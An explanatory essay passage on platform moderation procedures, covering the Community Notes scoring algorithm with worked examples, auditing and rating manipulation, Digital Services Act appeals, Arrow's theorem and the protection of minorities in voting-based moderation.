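Here *μ* is an overall baseline, *i*ᵤ measures how generously the user rates, and *i*ₙ measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers these factors from patterns of agreement, by finding the values that best fit all the ratings, without anyone labeling users as left-wing or right-wing.

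The core rule shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). A score of −0.08 or less means "not helpful", and notes in between need more ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (November 2026) reports that X recalculates the scores every hour from about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people rate two notes as either helpful or not helpful. 900 of the people have a viewpoint factor of 1, and the other 100 have −1. Let *μ* be 0.3 and every *i*ᵤ be 0.

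| | Helpful, first camp (900) | Helpful, second camp (100) | Helpful, everyone | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Note Q | 80% | 70% | 79% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

For note P, the two camps' averages give 0.9 = 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ and 0.1 = 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ. Adding them gives *i*ₙ = 0.2. A simple vote would favour P, but the algorithm attributes most of P's support to viewpoint and shows only Q. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes this as requiring a note to get high enough predicted ratings from both camps.

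The real calculation also has a penalty that pulls *i*ₙ towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that the penalty has the same effect as giving each new note about nine imaginary ratings of no helpfulness. If the two camps are equally represented and a note would score *q* with unlimited ratings, its score after *k* ratings is roughly

*i*ₙ = *qk*/(*k* + 9).

A note with a *q* of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with a *q* of 0.45 needs 72. This guards against publishing a note because a few early raters happened to like it, but it also delays useful notes, and those that attract few raters may never appear. In a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the writer notes criticism that Community Notes appear too slowly and says X responded in November 2025 by announcing a trial of a new way to combine ratings.

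### Checking Community Notes

X publishes the code and the ratings, so people can check the procedure by running it, without cryptography. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), a study by outside researchers, used the published code to recalculate the notes' scores and viewpoint factors.

Reproducing a particular decision takes more care. A new rating can change the estimates for users and other notes, so a note's score may change within an hour. Kroll and colleagues warned that disclosing a rule does little good if the system changes before anyone can analyse it. To check why X showed a note at noon last Tuesday, someone would need the ratings and the version of the code from that hour. X could publish an hourly commitment to both, which would prevent it from altering them later.

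A successful rerun shows that X followed its procedure, but researchers have to check the note against the facts to find out whether it is true. *Community Notes* cites emerging evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. Researchers can test accuracy this way because the facts are an independent standard, but there is no such standard in the performer's case.

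A rerun would also reproduce the effects of manipulation. In the example, note P fails because only 10 of the 100 people in the second camp like it. Suppose P's supporters create 80 accounts and first use them to rate other notes as that camp would, so that the algorithm gives each account a factor of −1. If all 80 then rate P helpful, the camp's approval rises to 90 out of 180, or 50 per cent. If we ignore the penalty, *i*ₙ rises to 0.40 and P appears, and running the code again on the published ratings would give the same result.

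*Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, mentions defences that X has added to the core algorithm, such as looking for groups of accounts that rate the same notes and waiting for more ratings before settling the status of some notes. These measures should make the attack in the example harder, though people planning an attack can also read the published code.

Honest participants may also adapt to the system. Contributors gain or lose standing depending on whether others rate their notes helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) considers contributors who weigh their private beliefs against the penalty for disagreeing. If enough people rate notes as they expect others to, the consensus the algorithm finds will partly reflect their guesses about each other's ratings.

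### Appeals under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach through law. It does not define hate speech, but it gives users of online platforms several procedural rights when a platform restricts their posts:

1. **Reasons.** The platform must explain which law or which of its own rules the post broke, what facts it relied on and whether it used automated means.
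2. **An internal complaint.** Users can complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not leave them to automated systems alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform keeps it.
3. **Outside review.** Users can take the dispute to a body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Its decision does not bind the platform.

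Users can also go to court. The smallest companies are exempt from many of these duties.

These rights would help the performer even if nobody agreed on a definition of hate speech. The explanation might show that the classifier had ignored who was speaking, and a reviewer could then correct the mistake. Reviewers would also hear from both sides, because the performer and someone who reported the post could both complain.

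The share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse is a natural measure of how well this works, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 1 per cent of the removals, or 10,000, are mistakes. If one in ten users appeals a mistaken removal and one in a thousand appeals a correct one, there will be 1,000 justified appeals and 990 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would then reverse about half of the appealed decisions, even though 99 per cent of all removals were right.

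The calculation also assumes that each removal was either right or a mistake. When a reviewer reverses a decision about a slur, the platform may have misapplied its rule, or the reviewer may have read an unclear rule differently. A reversal rate combines both. If two review bodies independently decided the same sample of appeals, the share on which they disagreed would roughly show how many outcomes depended on the reviewer.

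### Disagreement about the procedure

People who disagree about slurs will probably also disagree about who should decide. The performer might want a panel of gay users, while someone who objects to the word in any context might prefer one drawn from the general public. Each can predict which panel would favour their side, so the dispute about the outcome can reappear as a dispute about the procedure.

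One reply is that people need to agree on a procedure only once, but would have to argue about outcomes post by post. A procedure that covers thousands of cases will also produce some verdicts each person likes. Rawls imagines delegates to a constitutional convention who know general facts about their society but not their own place in it, so they cannot design the constitution to favour themselves. But real users know whether they are gay and which slurs people use against them. Still, they cannot foresee every future dispute, and someone who wants a friendly panel today might worry about who will control it in ten years.

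El-Mhamdi and colleagues could add that a platform cannot avoid having some procedure. A platform that refuses to specify one still makes decisions, and its managers can change how it makes them whenever they like. If the procedure is published, many people may dislike it, but they at least know exactly what they are criticising.

Rawls raises a harder problem for the comparison with constitutions. He assumes that the delegates already share principles of justice and use them to judge which constitution is most likely to produce just laws. Without such a standard, he writes, "the problem of constitutional design is not well posed". So people cannot choose a moderation procedure sensibly if they have no idea what good moderation looks like. They may not need a complete standard, however. Most people would reject a panel that regularly allowed calls for massacres, and that judgment rules out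 some procedures, but it would not help them choose between two panels that differ only on reclaimed slurs.

Some critics of platform regulation object to "procedural fetishism", a focus on process at the expense of what platforms do to people. *Lecture II* (2024), on justice in online communication, accepts that substance may matter most but also defends procedure, partly because consistent and open enforcement helps people relate to each other as equals. This seems right, since a user has a legitimate complaint if a platform secretly applies a stricter rule to them, even if the rule is a good one.

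### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that voting procedures face a general limit. Consider three moderators who can keep a post, add a warning label or remove it:

- The first prefers keep, then label, then remove.
- The second prefers label, then remove, then keep.
- The third prefers remove, then keep, then label, perhaps because labels seem patronising.

On a panel of three moderators, two prefer keeping a post to labeling it, two prefer labeling it to removing it, and two prefer removing it to keeping it. Whichever option the panel chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. If the moderators vote on two options at a time, the order determines the result. If they start with keep against label, keep wins and then loses to remove. If they start with label against remove, label wins and then loses to keep. The person who sets the order can therefore pick the outcome, and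 a proof that the votes were counted correctly would be valid whichever outcome that person picked.

Arrow showed that replacing majority voting does not remove every such problem. With more than two options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
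- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The Borda rule violates the last condition. When the volunteer moved pantry B to the bottom of a ranking, A overtook B, although every voter still ranked A and B in the same order.

This limits what people can reasonably expect of a procedure, but they can still specify one. The Borda rule is precise, and a computer can easily check that someone has applied it. The theorem also does not apply with only two options, so a panel that can only keep or remove a post may use a simple majority vote.

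With more options, people's preferences may be orderly enough to avoid the problem. Suppose the options run from lenient to strict, and each moderator likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the panel has an odd number of members, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, with the median member's favourite at the top. The third moderator breaks this pattern by ranking both extremes above the label. Another solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to have people grade each option, for example as good, acceptable or terrible, and rank the options by median grade.

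A platform can therefore choose which of Arrow's conditions to give up, or collect more than rankings. It should choose before it sees the votes, since different methods can produce different winners from the same opinions.

### Minorities and captured procedures

Majority rule is especially risky when a small group bears most of the harm. Suppose a platform adapts the Community Notes algorithm to decide which posts are acceptable, again with a baseline of 0.3. A post insults a group that makes up 3 per cent of each political camp. Only 10 per cent of the group find the post acceptable, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else. Each camp's average is then 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.779, which gives the post a score of about 0.48, above the 0.40 threshold. The score would have been 0.50 if the group had agreed with everyone else, so its objections lowered the score by only about 0.02.

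Requiring support from both camps does not help the group, because the group is not one of the camps. X uses a single viewpoint factor to avoid overfitting, although *Two Fault Lines* reports that X expects to add more as its data grows. A single factor tends to capture the division that explains most of the ratings, which on a large platform is unlikely to be the one between a small minority and everyone else.

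A platform could give the group its own vote, for example by keeping a post only if both the general score and the group's average pass a threshold. Engineers could specify this rule exactly and prove that the platform followed it. But the platform would have to know who belonged to the group, which some members might not want to disclose. Members also disagree. The performer might want gay users to have the power to keep a post that the majority would remove, while another gay user might want the power to remove it.

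Constitutions can also protect minorities by putting basic rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. A platform could likewise forbid panels from approving threats against a group or removing posts merely because the poster is gay. Such limits would prevent some of the worst decisions, but would leave most disputes about reclaimed slurs to the panels.

A procedure can also fail because someone has skewed who takes part in it. If a platform fills its list of 1,000 eligible moderators with people who share its managers' views, it can still draw five at random, count their votes honestly and prove that it did both. Pressure groups could also skew the list by recruiting their supporters as volunteers.

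An independent body could choose the moderators, and outsiders could compare the panel's members and decisions with the wider population. Public records would make this easier, and a fixed rule would prevent the platform from changing the membership requirements just before an important appeal. But people would have to decide whom the panel should represent before they could tell whether it was biased. They would also have to check that the voters were real, because a digital signature can prove that no account voted twice but can't show whether two accounts belong to the same person.
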